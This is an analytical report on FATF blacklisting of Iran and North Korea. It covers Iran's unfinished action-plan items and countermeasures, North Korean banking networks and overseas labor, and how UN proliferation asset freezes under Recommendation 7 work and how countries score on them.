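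In October 2025 the FATF judged Iran's reservations to the Palermo Convention "overly broad" and found that Iranian law did not meet its standards on organized crime. It did not assess Iran's reservations to the Terrorist Financing Convention. Hadi Khani, the head of Iran's financial intelligence unit, said this was because Iran had approved that convention after submitting its report, according to Trend's *Iran, FATF to continue talks on financial reform cooperation*. He also said the FATF had accepted Iran's documents on the Palermo conditions, and that they needed further legal study. His claim that the FATF accepted the documents is hard to reconcile with its published verdict, unless he meant only that it had received them.

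Iran sent an update on both conventions in January 2026. In February the FATF found Iran's reservations to both conventions overly broad, and it repeated that finding in June.

### When the four countermeasures appeared

On 24 October 2025 the FATF named two specific countermeasures against Iran, neither of which mentioned virtual assets. In its next list, issued on 13 February 2026, it called for four, which also covered virtual assets. The FATF was still calling for the same four in October 2026.

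| What the FATF asked countries to restrict | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian firms opening offices abroad | Banks and other financial institutions | Virtual asset service providers added |
| Foreign firms opening offices in Iran | Banks and other financial institutions | Virtual asset service providers added |
| Business relationships and transactions | No specific request | Limit them "on a risk basis", including virtual asset transactions |
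| Correspondent relationships | No specific request | Forbid new ones and review existing ones, including those with virtual asset service providers |

The measures on correspondent accounts and transactions matter most, because few banks were trying to open branches in Tehran. The two measures on offices are also less strict than they appear, because a country can either refuse permission for an office or "otherwise" take into account that Iran's controls are inadequate. A government that lets an Iranian bank open a branch under closer supervision could therefore still claim to comply.

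Not all of these restrictions were new in practice. The FATF had asked every country for effective countermeasures since 2020, and a government could already have banned new correspondent accounts under that general call. The longer list makes it harder for a government to comply with token measures and gives assessors specific measures to check. In February the FATF also asked countries to handle personal remittances and payments for food, medicine and diplomatic missions according to risk.

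The FATF's October 2026 statement kept the four measures but changed the assessment of Iran's reforms. Newsroom America reported that FinCEN told American banks the FATF "continues" to call for the measures. According to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), Iran reported again in September, and the FATF credited it with limited progress for developing a framework to receive foreign requests to freeze assets.

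This concession is small because a framework for receiving freeze requests may lead to no freezes. Under FATF standards, a country that receives such a request must decide promptly whether there are reasonable grounds to freeze the assets, but it may decide that there are not. Still, in February and June the FATF had counted five Iranian reports from 2024 and 2025 and found no material change in the action plan.

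The FATF also said more plainly that Iran's laws on terrorist financing and asset freezes had "fundamental deficiencies", and called on Iran to amend its primary legislation to remove any exceptions that fall outside FATF standards. Pezeshkian's government therefore needs parliament to pass new laws to finish the plan, because regulations won't be enough, and the Guardian Council would probably have to approve those laws.

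### The six unfinished items

1. **Terrorist financing as a crime.** Iran must remove an exemption for designated groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". Iran International's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* connects the exemption with Tehran's support for armed groups opposed to Israel, such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.
2. **Terrorist assets.** Iran must identify and freeze these in line with Security Council resolutions. The Council has put al-Qaeda and Islamic State on its sanctions lists but not Hamas or Hezbollah, so this item would not automatically make Iran freeze its allies' money.
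3. **Customer checks.** Iran must have adequate rules on how banks identify and monitor customers, and be able to enforce them.
4. **Unlicensed money transfer.** Iran must show how it finds and punishes people who move money for others without a license.
5. **The two conventions.** Iran must bring its ratification and domestic law into line with FATF standards, and clarify how it can help foreign investigators.
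6. **Wire transfers.** Iran must ensure that its banks check that payments carry full details of payer and payee.

Iran could complete all six items FATF requires without shutting down any centrifuges or admitting nuclear inspectors, and ending uranium enrichment would not complete any of them.

Some of the items would still help anyone tracing payments for weapons parts. A bank in Dubai that sees the true payer on an Iranian transfer is more likely to recognize a front for the defense ministry. Customer checks inside Iran would probably help less. The FATF's model depends on a government that wants its banks to catch criminals, but Iran's banks would have to report their own government's procurement agents.

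### Is the listing a nonproliferation measure?

Iran's blacklisting did not legally begin as a nonproliferation measure. The FATF had no mandate on proliferation financing when it issued its first warning about Iran in 2007, and its 2009 call for countermeasures cited only money laundering and terrorist financing. The distinction is especially clear in the FATF's June 2016 statement, which expressed concern about weapons of mass destruction in its entry on North Korea, while the adjacent entry on Iran mentioned terrorist financing twice and did not mention weapons.

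By October 2025, the FATF had begun to justify the countermeasures by the "terrorist financing and proliferation financing threats emanating from Iran". It also referred to UN resolutions on Iran's nuclear obligations, which had come back into force a month earlier through the snapback procedure and fell under Recommendation 7 again. According to Trend, Khani said the FATF had mentioned the resolutions only because it monitors how countries carry out Security Council decisions. But countries must follow Recommendation 7 whether or not Iran is on the blacklist, and the FATF went further by giving proliferation financing as a reason for the countermeasures. It did not add a nuclear item to the plan, so the conditions for Iran's removal from the blacklist still do not cover proliferation.

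The evidence suggests that Iran's nuclear program motivated at least some FATF members from the beginning. FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Increasing Money Laundering Threat* (2007) relayed the first FATF warning to American banks within days, and also covered the financing of weapons of mass destruction. On 19 October 2007 the G7 finance ministers (2007) commended the FATF for studying proliferation finance, and in the next sentence urged it to work intensively with countries that had failed to recognize international standards. The Security Council was also tightening its nuclear sanctions during these months. On 3 March 2008, four days after the FATF's second warning, it called on states to be vigilant about dealings with Iranian banks.

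None of this proves that the nuclear program was the main motive. The FATF had 34 members in 2007, among them Russia and China, and they may have agreed to the same text for different reasons. Iran's funding of armed groups was also a serious concern, and would be enough on its own to explain why the FATF treated Iran more harshly than Turkmenistan.

Later events also count against the idea that the FATF was simply carrying out American nuclear policy. President Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, but the FATF kept countermeasures suspended for another 21 months. When it began to restore them, it followed dates it had announced in advance and cited a failure that Iran did not deny. Iran's then foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the October 2019 decision "completely politically motivated", according to the Crisis Group. Four months later, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo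 welcomed the full return of countermeasures and demanded that Iran "act like a normal nation" (Crisis Group 2020). His demand shows that Washington wanted more than treaty ratification, but not that other FATF members shared its aims.

The listing can hinder weapons programs only indirectly, by giving banks another reason to refuse all kinds of Iranian payments, including those for parts.

Some governments probably wanted a nonproliferation measure from the start, and the FATF gave them one using rules written for another purpose. This makes the listing awkward to use in nuclear talks. If negotiators offered Iran relief from the FATF in exchange for limits on enrichment, they would run into the FATF's own terms, which tie that relief to different reforms. The plenary showed that it can be lenient when the timing is convenient by suspending countermeasures in 2016, but even then it asked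 for an action plan on money laundering and terrorist financing.

### The dispute inside Iran

Pezeshkian argues that unresolved financial restrictions are damaging the economy and that Iran should cooperate with the FATF. By October 2026, the economy was in deep trouble, with high inflation and an American naval blockade affecting oil exports, according to Rudaw's *Iran to remain on financial blacklist over terrorism financing concerns*. Al Jazeera's *Iran seeks to get out of FATF blacklist amid domestic political divisions* reported that the FATF's measures had helped make international transactions difficult or impossible for Iranian banks.

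Iranian officials have not always admitted this. When countermeasures returned in February 2020, the central bank governor, Abdolnasser Hemmati, said they would not obstruct foreign trade or upset the exchange rate, according to Otagh Iran Online's *Iran remains on FATF blacklist*. A central banker has good reason to say that on the day of bad news, even if he doesn't believe it. He may also have been partly right, because American sanctions had already driven away most of the banks that the FATF could have deterred.

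Hardline opponents of compliance worry first about secrecy. Ava Today's *Financial Action Task Force Again Keeps Iran on High-Risk List* (2026) reports a warning from the newspaper *Kayhan* that compliance would hand Iran's financial data to its enemies. Taken literally, the warning is exaggerated, because the FATF does not collect bank records and a government can refuse a request for help under the Palermo Convention if it thinks helping would harm its security.

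But Iran does rely on concealment to trade under sanctions. In November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and key staff, according to *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*. Requiring full payer details on wire transfers and cracking down on unlicensed dealers would make some of this business harder to hide. Iran probably could not make the reforms that would reassure foreign banks without also helping American investigators.

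Ava Today reports that critics also fear the plan would threaten Iran's support for Hezbollah. They are right about this. If Iran removed the exemption for groups fighting foreign occupation, some of its foreign policy would be a crime under its own law. Iranian prosecutors are unlikely to charge the Revolutionary Guards, but foreign governments could cite the law in requests for help, and the FATF would ask why there were no prosecutions.

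They also object that Iran would give all this up for nothing while American sanctions last. On 5 October 2026 the US Treasury warned foreign banks that they risked sanctions if they kept doing business with Iran or its financial sector, according to the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 5, 2026*, 2026). The penalties can include strict conditions on a bank's correspondent accounts in the United States. A bank that fears losing those accounts won't return to Iran just because the FATF has approved a statute. Even Rudaw's report says that compliance could improve access to financial services but would not automatically remove American sanctions.

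The FATF's consensus rule strengthens the objection, because the United States could probably keep Iran on the list alone even if Iran finished the plan. The FATF has not promised much for partial compliance either. It has said it will "decide on next steps" if Iran properly ratifies and implements both conventions, and those steps may or may not include suspending countermeasures.

Pezeshkian still has a reasonable case for compliance, but it depends on longer-term benefits. Compliance would help most with banks that do little American business, since they have less to fear from Washington and more reason to care about their own regulators. It would also prepare Iran for a future deal with the United States. If Washington lifted its sanctions while Iran was still on the blacklist, cautious banks would still have a reason to stay away, and Iran would need years to pass the laws, show that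 they worked and host an inspection. Starting early makes much more sense if a deal is likely within that time.

Events in 2025 and 2026 have made this case harder to argue in Tehran. After Iran ratified Palermo, Khani told a meeting of the Eurasian Group, a regional body in the FATF's network, that he expected the FATF to respond with confidence-building steps, as Iran Daily's *Iran at EAG meeting calls on FATF to take trust-building steps* reported. Iran then ratified the second convention, but within four months the FATF had rejected Iran's reservations to both and doubled the number of countermeasures it named.

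## North Korea on the FATF blacklist since 2011

North Korea hardly deals with the FATF, unlike Iran, which argues with the organization about the terms for getting off the blacklist. The FATF has continuously called for countermeasures against North Korea since February 2011, and in 2016 the UN Security Council made most of those restrictions legally binding. North Korean bankers then lost most of their foreign bases, but bankers in Russia and, apparently, China still moved hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 and 2024.

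### How the listing began

In February 2010 the FATF named North Korea among several countries that had not agreed to an action plan. The North Korean government had not answered the FATF's requests for talks. On 25 February 2011 the FATF called for countermeasures against North Korea, citing weak defenses against money laundering and terrorist financing. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices by then, but the FATF did not mention them in its statement.

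The 2011 call left most of the details to governments, as the 2009 call on Iran had done. In its June 2026 statement, FATF wrote that it had been asking since 2011 for its three current measures, which cover correspondent accounts, branches and other business. The early text supports that claim only loosely. FATF did not explicitly ask for accounts and branches to be closed until after the Security Council had ordered it.

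North Korea once tried to improve its standing. In July 2014 it became an observer at the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, the FATF's regional partner body, and it later wrote to the FATF committing to an action plan. The FATF took note of the letter but kept its countermeasures in place. In January 2016 North Korea tested another nuclear device, and the Security Council responded with much harsher financial sanctions.

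### Which measures repeat a UN duty

In 2006, Security Council Resolution 1718 ordered countries to freeze the assets of named North Korean persons and companies. Resolution 2270, of March 2016, covered all North Korean banks. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016), so China and Russia both supported it. Countries had 90 days to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks and close those banks' offices. The EU rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 26* gives the deadline as 31 May 2016. The Superintendencia de Bancos de Panamá, which had relayed the American warning about Banco Delta Asia in 2005, quoted the new duties to its banks in *Circular 084 2016* (2016).

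The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2321* in November 2016, after another nuclear test. Until then, countries had to stop financial support for trade with North Korea only where it could help the weapons program. The resolution banned all such support, including export credits, guarantees and insurance, unless the Council's sanctions committee approved it. It also required countries to expel people who worked for North Korean financial institutions, as the legal commentary *United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, 2375* (2017) explains.

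| FATF measure | Matching UN duty | What the FATF adds |
|---|---|---|
| End correspondent relationships with North Korean banks | Resolution 2270 bans new ones and requires countries to end existing ones | No new restriction |
| Close North Korean banks' branches and subsidiaries | Resolution 2270 requires this, and covers representative offices too | No new restriction |
| Limit business and transactions with North Korean persons | Resolution 1718 freezes named persons' assets; Resolution 2321 bans financial support for trade and allows each embassy and each diplomat one bank account | Covers people and payments outside these bans |

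The FATF goes further than UN sanctions by asking countries to limit business with North Korean persons, even in goods that the sanctions do not forbid anyone to buy, such as wigs and false eyelashes. These products made up nearly 60 percent of North Korea's exports to an unnamed neighboring country in the first half of 2024, according to FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025). It's arguable whether a bank that simply passes on the buyer's payment is giving "financial support" for trade, but it is clearly doing business with a North Korean person. The bank has good reason to look closely, because the trading companies that make the wigs answer to organizations on the UN sanctions list. But firms in the neighboring country finish and export the wigs, so a bank further down the chain sees only a supplier from that country.

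The FATF's call can matter even where it repeats a UN obligation. In June 2026 the FATF said it would monitor how countries apply both the asset freezes and the countermeasures, and a government may care more about its FATF ratings than about failing to answer a UN committee's letter. The listing also directly triggers some national rules. For example, HM Treasury describes enhanced due diligence that British banks must apply whether or not a customer is on a sanctions list.

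The UN rules are more explicit about exceptions. Resolution 2321 lets the sanctions committee approve foreign bank accounts in North Korea for humanitarian aid, embassies and UN agencies. The FATF asks countries to take similar care with Iran, but its June 2026 entry on North Korea contains no such request.

### The bankers who stayed abroad

In 2016, 14 countries hosted North Korean bankers. FATF reported in 2025 that the number had fallen to four, because some governments enforced the sanctions and North Korea withdrew some staff. The latest departures were from Indonesia and Libya in late 2023. More than 50 banking representatives were still working abroad in mid-2024, although their hosts had a duty to expel them. From 2023 to at least mid-2024, those in Russia and a "neighbouring country" helped make transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars. North Korea borders only China,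 Russia and South Korea, so the unnamed country is almost certainly China, a FATF member.

The drop from 14 host countries to four is progress, but it may overstate the damage to North Korea. The FATF did not say how many bankers there were in 2016, and a banker expelled from one country can start again in another. The FATF also did not separate the effect of its own listing from that of the UN resolutions. Indonesia, unlike Libya, had an incentive to cooperate because it was applying for FATF membership. It joined in October 2023, around the time the bankers left, which hints that the FATF mattered there.

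A representative can work without a branch or a correspondent account. In May 2020 American prosecutors unsealed charges against 28 North Koreans and five Chinese citizens. They accused the group of moving more than $2.5 billion for North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank through over 250 front companies. A simplified version of such a scheme works as follows:

1. The representative sets up a local company, or pays a local businessman for the use of one, and the company opens an ordinary bank account.
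2. A buyer of North Korean goods pays into that account.
3. When an agency in Pyongyang wants to import something, the representative has the company pay the supplier out of the same balance.
4. The bank in Pyongyang adjusts its own books to show who has earned and spent the money.

The money never has to enter North Korea, and the banks that handle the two payments may not see a North Korean name. Closing correspondent accounts does little against this method because the front company has its own account. Expelling the representative would do more. Resolution 2321 requires expulsion, but it is not one of the FATF's three measures.

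### The treaty with Russia

Russia and North Korea signed a strategic partnership treaty in June 2024, and it took effect late that year. According to FATF, the two governments promise to create favorable conditions for economic cooperation in areas including finance and banking. FATF warned that renewed banking ties could create new vulnerabilities, because several North Korean banks and their overseas representatives are on the UN sanctions list.

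The promise is vague and does not by itself open any accounts. A Russian bank that opened a correspondent account for a North Korean one would still breach Resolution 2270, unless the sanctions committee had approved the account. But some of this business apparently began before the treaty. In September 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a network that it accused of arranging accounts for North Korean banks at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia under Russian control. One FATF delegation also reported that a North Korean banker in Russia helped arrange a deal in January 2024 to send construction workers there.

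Russian banks have less reason than most to fear losing access to the dollar, because the United States has already cut off many of the largest over the war in Ukraine. They can also settle payments with North Korea in rubles, so the payments don't pass through New York banks that could block them. The treaty's main effect may be to assure Russian bankers that their own government won't punish them.

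### The end of the UN Panel of Experts

Until 2024, much of the public evidence about these networks came from a UN Panel of Experts, which investigated sanctions violations and reported to the Security Council's sanctions committee twice a year. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate expired on 30 April.

According to the FATF, many countries used the Panel's reports to assess their own proliferation-financing risk. The reports described particular ships, companies and bankers, which a small country with no intelligence service in the region could hardly have identified itself. The FATF now requires countries to assess this risk, and in June 2026 it repeated that the end of the Panel makes reliable information harder to get. The FATF's own published figures on North Korean bankers stop in mid-2024.

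The UN sanctions list was already going out of date. FATF noted in 2025 that the Security Council's 1718 Committee had added no names for years, so a bank that screens only against the UN list will miss newer front companies. The committee still maintains existing entries, and amended one on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). It had no chair at the start of May 2026 because Council members could not agree on how to share out such posts, as Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains.

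In October 2024, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the Panel's work outside the UN. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. The MSMT published a report on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia in May 2025 and one on cyber operations and IT workers in October 2025. Its members presented the second report at UN headquarters in January 2026. The MSMT published a third report, on overseas labor, in September.

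The MSMT can be blunter than the Panel, whose members included a Russian and a Chinese expert. But all 11 governments are American allies or close partners, and they supply much of the evidence themselves. Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate. North Korea predictably calls it a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*), and a government in Africa or Southeast Asia that doesn't want to act can use the same argument as an excuse.

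The participating countries seem to recognize the problem. They gave 35 countries advance notice of the third report's findings and included replies that contained new information. In the joint statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), they asked the Council to bring back the Panel at its former strength, though Russia could veto that too.

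### Workers abroad and their wages

The Security Council banned North Koreans from earning income abroad in 2017 and told countries to send them home by 2019. Yet between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). They earned the North Korean government an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most were in China, while 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia, where some built military drones. The report alleges that the Russian government gives workers student visas to disguise them as students. North Korea takes 80 to 90 percent of workers' wages, and sometimes more than they earn.

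The estimates are rough and only loosely consistent. Pairing the low figures for workers and revenue, and then the high ones, gives about $7,900 to $12,600 per worker a year. But the MSMT puts average wages in Russia at only $7,500 a year, and says monthly wages there can be up to five times those in China. The totals therefore look high unless a well-paid minority raises the average. That minority may be IT workers, who the MSMT says can earn up to $10,000 a month in Russia and China.

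A North Korean IT worker typically uses a stolen or borrowed identity to get a remote job, sometimes with an American company. The employer pays the salary into an account in that person's name, and accomplices pass the money on. The payment looks like an ordinary domestic salary to the employer's bank, so North Korea's blacklisting doesn't affect it. The second MSMT report found that most of these workers were based in China, with others in Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries, according to The Express Tribune (2025). 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes their work on healthcare systems, gambling sites and animation, among other things. Some probably also helped with cryptocurrency thefts.

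Banks can still catch some of this money after the first payment, for instance when several salaries in different names end up in one account. Employers are better placed to stop it because they can check who they are hiring, but the FATF's standards do not apply to ordinary companies that hire programmers.

### Why North Korea has little reason to comply

In October 2026 the FATF repeated its three measures against North Korea, according to FIN-FSA. The June 2026 entry on North Korea lists no reforms and no reward for making them, whereas Iran, which wants to be readmitted, has a list of reforms to complete and a possible suspension of countermeasures to work toward.

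Even a serious reform program would gain North Korea very little. If the FATF removed it from the blacklist, UN Security Council Resolution 2270 would still forbid foreign banks to open correspondent accounts for North Korean banks. Only the Security Council can lift that ban, and the United States, Britain and France can each veto the change. They would almost certainly want limits on North Korea's nuclear weapons first, which the FATF's standards do not cover.

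North Korea had more to lose in the past. It spent over a year trying to recover $25 million from Macau, and in 2014 it sent a letter to improve its relationship with the FATF. Resolution 2321 still allowed it to export up to about $400 million of coal a year from 2017, until the Security Council banned all its coal exports in August 2017. The MSMT estimates that North Korea earned more than $400 million from illegal labor alone in 2025.

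North Korea's public statements are defiant. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said no new sanctions would block the country's development, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026). In late October the 11 MSMT countries and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activities and overseas workers in a joint statement. The ministry called that statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government under sanctions would say this whether or not they hurt, but North Korea's indifference to the FATF is easier to believe because the FATF has so little to offer it.

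The countermeasures work mainly by influencing the countries where North Korea does business. A government that wants foreign investment and a good FATF rating has a reason to expel North Korean bankers, and most countries that once hosted them no longer do. China and Russia have strategic reasons to tolerate the bankers, and the FATF has not persuaded either country to expel them.

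## Recommendation 7 and the duty to freeze assets without delay

Recommendation 7 covers only the people and companies that the UN Security Council lists over weapons of mass destruction, whereas countermeasures cover a whole country. Every country is supposed to freeze the listed parties' assets within hours of a listing. The FATF has assessed nearly every country on this duty, and by April 2025 it had found only about one in six effective at it in practice.

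### From voluntary advice to a graded standard

The Security Council ordered its first asset freezes over the North Korean and Iranian weapons programs in 2006, and many governments did not know how to carry them out. The FATF's *Guidance Regarding the Implementation of Financial Provisions of United Nations Security Council* (2007) said that its advice was not binding and would play no part in mutual evaluations. Even so, it contained most of the later standard. It advised governments to freeze assets without delay or prior notice, send the names to banks immediately, and release any money frozen by mistake. An annex added in September 2007 covered listed banks, whose innocent customers also need protection. The Council had listed one such bank, Iran's Bank Sepah, that March.

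A second paper, FATF's *Guidance Regarding the Implementation of Activity-Based Financial Prohibitions* (2007), covered Resolution 1737's ban on financial services connected with certain nuclear and missile goods for Iran, whoever the buyer was. This ban is harder for a bank to enforce than an asset freeze because the bank has to recognize goods such as centrifuge parts instead of a customer.

Few banks can tell whether a trade will supply a weapons programme, as the FATF explained in its *Proliferation Financing Report* (2008). Vacuum pumps, pressure gauges and spray dryers have civilian and weapons uses, and many such goods are sensitive only if they meet precise performance specifications. Weapons buyers had also switched from complete systems to components, which they bought through chains of brokers and front companies. Banks therefore knew much less about the final user than they had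 ten or twenty years earlier.

In October 2008 the FATF set up a team to work out what banks could usefully do. The team considered making proliferation financing a crime, adding customer checks, screening payments for sensitive goods, and freezing the assets of named people and companies. According to FATF's *Combating Proliferation Financing* (2010), banks strongly preferred lists of names. They already had the screening software, and a sanctions list let them freeze an account without much risk of a lawsuit. If governments asked them to judge the goods, some banks might stop serving an entire industry or country, and others might demand a letter from export-control officials before every doubtful payment.

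The team called financial measures "an important supplement to, but not a substitute for, effective export controls". The qualification was significant because only about 80 of 192 countries had export controls at the time.

In February 2012 the FATF turned one of these options into Recommendation 7, which covers only people and entities listed under UN sanctions aimed at particular countries' weapons programs. This option was practical because banks could carry it out, and it was probably also the easiest for the plenary to agree on. Russia and China are FATF members and can both block a name at the UN, so agreeing to it did not commit them to enforcing American or European lists. The following year the FATF merged its earlier advice into new guidance, *The Implementation of Financial Provisions of United Nations Security Council Resolutions*.

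### What a country has to do

The standard mainly requires countries to freeze a listed person's funds and other assets without delay, and to make sure that nobody provides that person with more, "directly or indirectly". *Recommendation 7*, published by CFATF, the FATF's Caribbean partner body, sets out the text with an older version of its interpretive note.

The freeze binds everyone in the country, including lawyers, property agents and cryptocurrency exchanges. Nobody may warn the owner beforehand, because the owner could then empty the account. Unlike confiscation, a freeze leaves legal title with the owner. Interest can still be paid into the account, but it is frozen too.

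The current interpretive note applies the freeze to assets that a listed person owns or controls, even jointly or indirectly, and to those of anyone acting on the person's behalf. The assets don't need a link to weapons. If a listed trading company owns a restaurant through a holding company, the bank must freeze the restaurant's account, even though the restaurant isn't listed. The FATF does not set an ownership threshold, but the US Treasury uses 50 percent for its own sanctions, adding together the shares of all listed owners.

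The ban on providing funds applies even to people who hold none of the listed person's assets. A factory that pays a listed company for a shipment violates the ban, and so does a bank that lends the company money.

Governments can release frozen money for basic expenses such as food and rent, but they must notify the UN sanctions committee first, and FATF noted in 2007 that they cannot release the money if the committee objects. Separate exemptions cover humanitarian aid. Listed Iranians may also pay debts under contracts they signed before their listing. The government must establish that the contract is unrelated to banned goods or services and that no listed person will receive the payment, and it must give the committee ten working days' notice.

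Banks must report the assets they freeze and any transactions that a listed person attempts. Supervisors must check that banks comply, and the law must provide penalties for failing to do so.

A country also needs a public procedure so that people who share a name with someone on the list can get their money unfrozen quickly once officials confirm the mistake. No country can take a name off the list by itself, so a person who really is on it must petition the UN, where the sanctions committee decides.

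In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN had listed over terrorism, because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or let him respond to it. FATF acknowledged in 2010 that legal challenges could greatly affect sanctions, and that the evidence for a listing often comes from intelligence services. A hearing before the freeze would defeat its purpose, so any protection has to come afterwards.

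### What "without delay" means

The FATF's glossary defines "without delay" as "ideally, within a matter of hours" of the UN's decision. Under this definition, countries should interpret the phrase in light of the need to stop the money from being moved out of reach. The definition sets no exact limit, but assessors generally accept anything up to about 24 hours.

Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze assets without delay. The delay is measured from the moment the Security Council or its committee lists the name, even if the UN's letter doesn't reach the foreign ministry until the following week, to the moment people in the country come under a legal duty to freeze. Nights and weekends count. How quickly banks then find the money is mainly a question of effectiveness.

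Countries can easily meet the 24-hour limit if their law applies changes to UN lists automatically, as Switzerland's has since 2016. In other countries, a freeze takes effect only after a minister signs an order or an official gazette prints the name. The EU normally puts UN listings into its own regulations, which in the past could take weeks, so several member states now apply the listings directly until the EU has acted.

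### One listing in two countries

A made-up example shows how much the legal route matters. Suppose a shipping agent has $4 million in a bank in country A and another $4 million in a bank in country B. Each bank limits the agent to $1 million in outgoing payments per working day. UN listings apply automatically in country A, while country B needs a ministerial order. The UN committee lists the agent at 3 p.m. on a Thursday in New York, which is 9 p.m. in both countries.

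| Local time | Hours since listing | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9 p.m. | 0 | The duty to freeze begins | No duty yet |
| Thursday, 10 p.m. | 1 | The agent sends out $1 million before the bank's software has the new name | The agent lawfully sends out $1 million |
| Friday, 2 a.m. | 5 | The bank loads the new list and blocks the remaining $3 million | The bank loads the same list and flags the account |
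| Friday, 9 a.m. | 12 | An analyst confirms the match and reports the freeze | An analyst confirms the match but has no order to act on; another $1 million leaves |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 84 | No change | The foreign ministry forwards the UN notice to the finance ministry; another $1 million leaves |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | 108 | No change | Officials draft the order; the last $1 million leaves |
| Thursday, noon | 159 | No change | The order takes effect, and the bank freezes an empty account |

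Before the freeze takes hold, the agent moves $1 million of the money in country A and all of it in country B. Country A's law left no period when the money could lawfully move, but the bank there took five hours to apply the freeze. The bank broke the law by letting the first payment through, and it could make such a breach less likely by loading the UN list every hour. In country B, the money could lawfully move for more than six and a half days.

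A real bank in country B might well refuse the payments anyway. It would have seen the name on the UN list, and in many countries the financial intelligence unit can suspend a suspicious payment for a few days. But without an order, the bank would lack the legal protection that made banks prefer sanctions lists, and it could be sued if it blocked the wrong customer.

Even an automatic law does not help if the target hears about the listing in advance. All 15 members of the Security Council sit on the sanctions committee and normally have several working days to object to a proposed name, so a government friendly to the target has time to warn it. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Under its rules the sanctions returned 30 days later, so anyone on the old Iranian list had a month's warning to move money that was not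 already frozen under another country's sanctions.

### How countries score

FATF grades each jurisdiction's law under Recommendation 7 and the law's results in practice under Immediate Outcome 11. The most recent worldwide figures are from April 2025 and cover 194 jurisdictions.

| Result | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Law fully compliant | 26 | 13% |
| Law largely compliant | 79 | 41% |
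| Law partially compliant or non-compliant | 89 | 46% |
| High or substantial effectiveness | 32 | 16% |

Only three countries had the top rating for effectiveness. Among the 38 FATF members, 45 percent had a high or substantial rating, compared with 10 percent of the other 156 jurisdictions.

Weak laws are only part of the problem. In 105 jurisdictions, the law was at least largely compliant with Recommendation 7, but only 32 jurisdictions overall were rated effective, so at least 73 had adequate laws but mediocre or poor results.

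The laws have improved slowly. RUSI, a British defense think tank, reviewed the ratings almost a decade after the standard came in and found that half of the countries were at least largely compliant. By April 2025, the figure was 54 percent. In the same review, RUSI found that half of the countries had the lowest rating for effectiveness.

Countries commonly fail the legal requirement to freeze assets "without delay," though estimates of how many fail vary widely. RUSI put the share at 20 percent. Rietbroek, in an article for a sanctions professionals' association, reported that the FATF had found only 34 percent of 59 sampled jurisdictions putting UN listings into effect without delay, so about two-thirds failed. The samples differed, and RUSI may have counted only the worst failures. Both figures are several years old.

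Slow freezes can contribute to a grey-listing. In the October 2025 update of the grey list (FATF 2025), one of the six items in Angola's action plan was to show that it could apply targeted financial sanctions without delay. The wording does not distinguish terrorism from proliferation. Terrorism is the more likely concern, because Recommendation 7 is not one of the six core Recommendations. But many governments use the same legal procedure for both kinds of sanctions, so fixing it for terrorism often fixes it for proliferation too.

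### Why good laws produce weak results

Belgium was one of the first countries evaluated in the new round. A team visited in January and February 2025, and the FATF published the results that December in *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025). The FATF rated Belgium's law on proliferation freezes largely compliant but its effectiveness only moderate. It told Belgium to improve its understanding of proliferation-financing risks and strengthen cooperation between its agencies.

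Other findings help explain the result. Belgium had not appointed any authority to license or supervise virtual asset service providers, so nobody systematically checked whether cryptocurrency exchanges froze the assets they were required to. Financial supervisors rarely imposed penalties and almost never published them or named the firms. Outside the financial sector there were few inspections despite high rates of non-compliance, and the FATF singled out diamond dealers as needing closer supervision. A Belgian bank with good software would probably still catch a listed customer, but a small dealer who had never been inspected might not know about the duty to freeze assets.

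Non-financial businesses have the same problem elsewhere. In the FATF study that Rietbroek described, their understanding of proliferation freezes was poor or unclear in 70 percent of cases. These businesses matter because a procurement agent who can't open a bank account may still be able to buy property or pay a lawyer to set up a company.

A team of assessors visited Malaysia in February 2025, according to FATF's *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025). They found a comprehensive legal framework, but Malaysia had never frozen any assets under the UN's proliferation sanctions, as the national news agency Bernama (2025) reported. The assessors also found several cases where officials or private firms had detected possible sanctions evasion.

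A country that has frozen no assets may have none to freeze, or it may have failed to find them. Malaysia had some exposure. In 2017 the UN's Panel of Experts reported that Glocom, a company selling military radios from Malaysia, had North Korea's main intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, behind it. The cases Malaysia later detected are evidence that its system works, and they outweigh its lack of freezes. Assessors have almost no evidence for judging a small country with little trade and no such cases.

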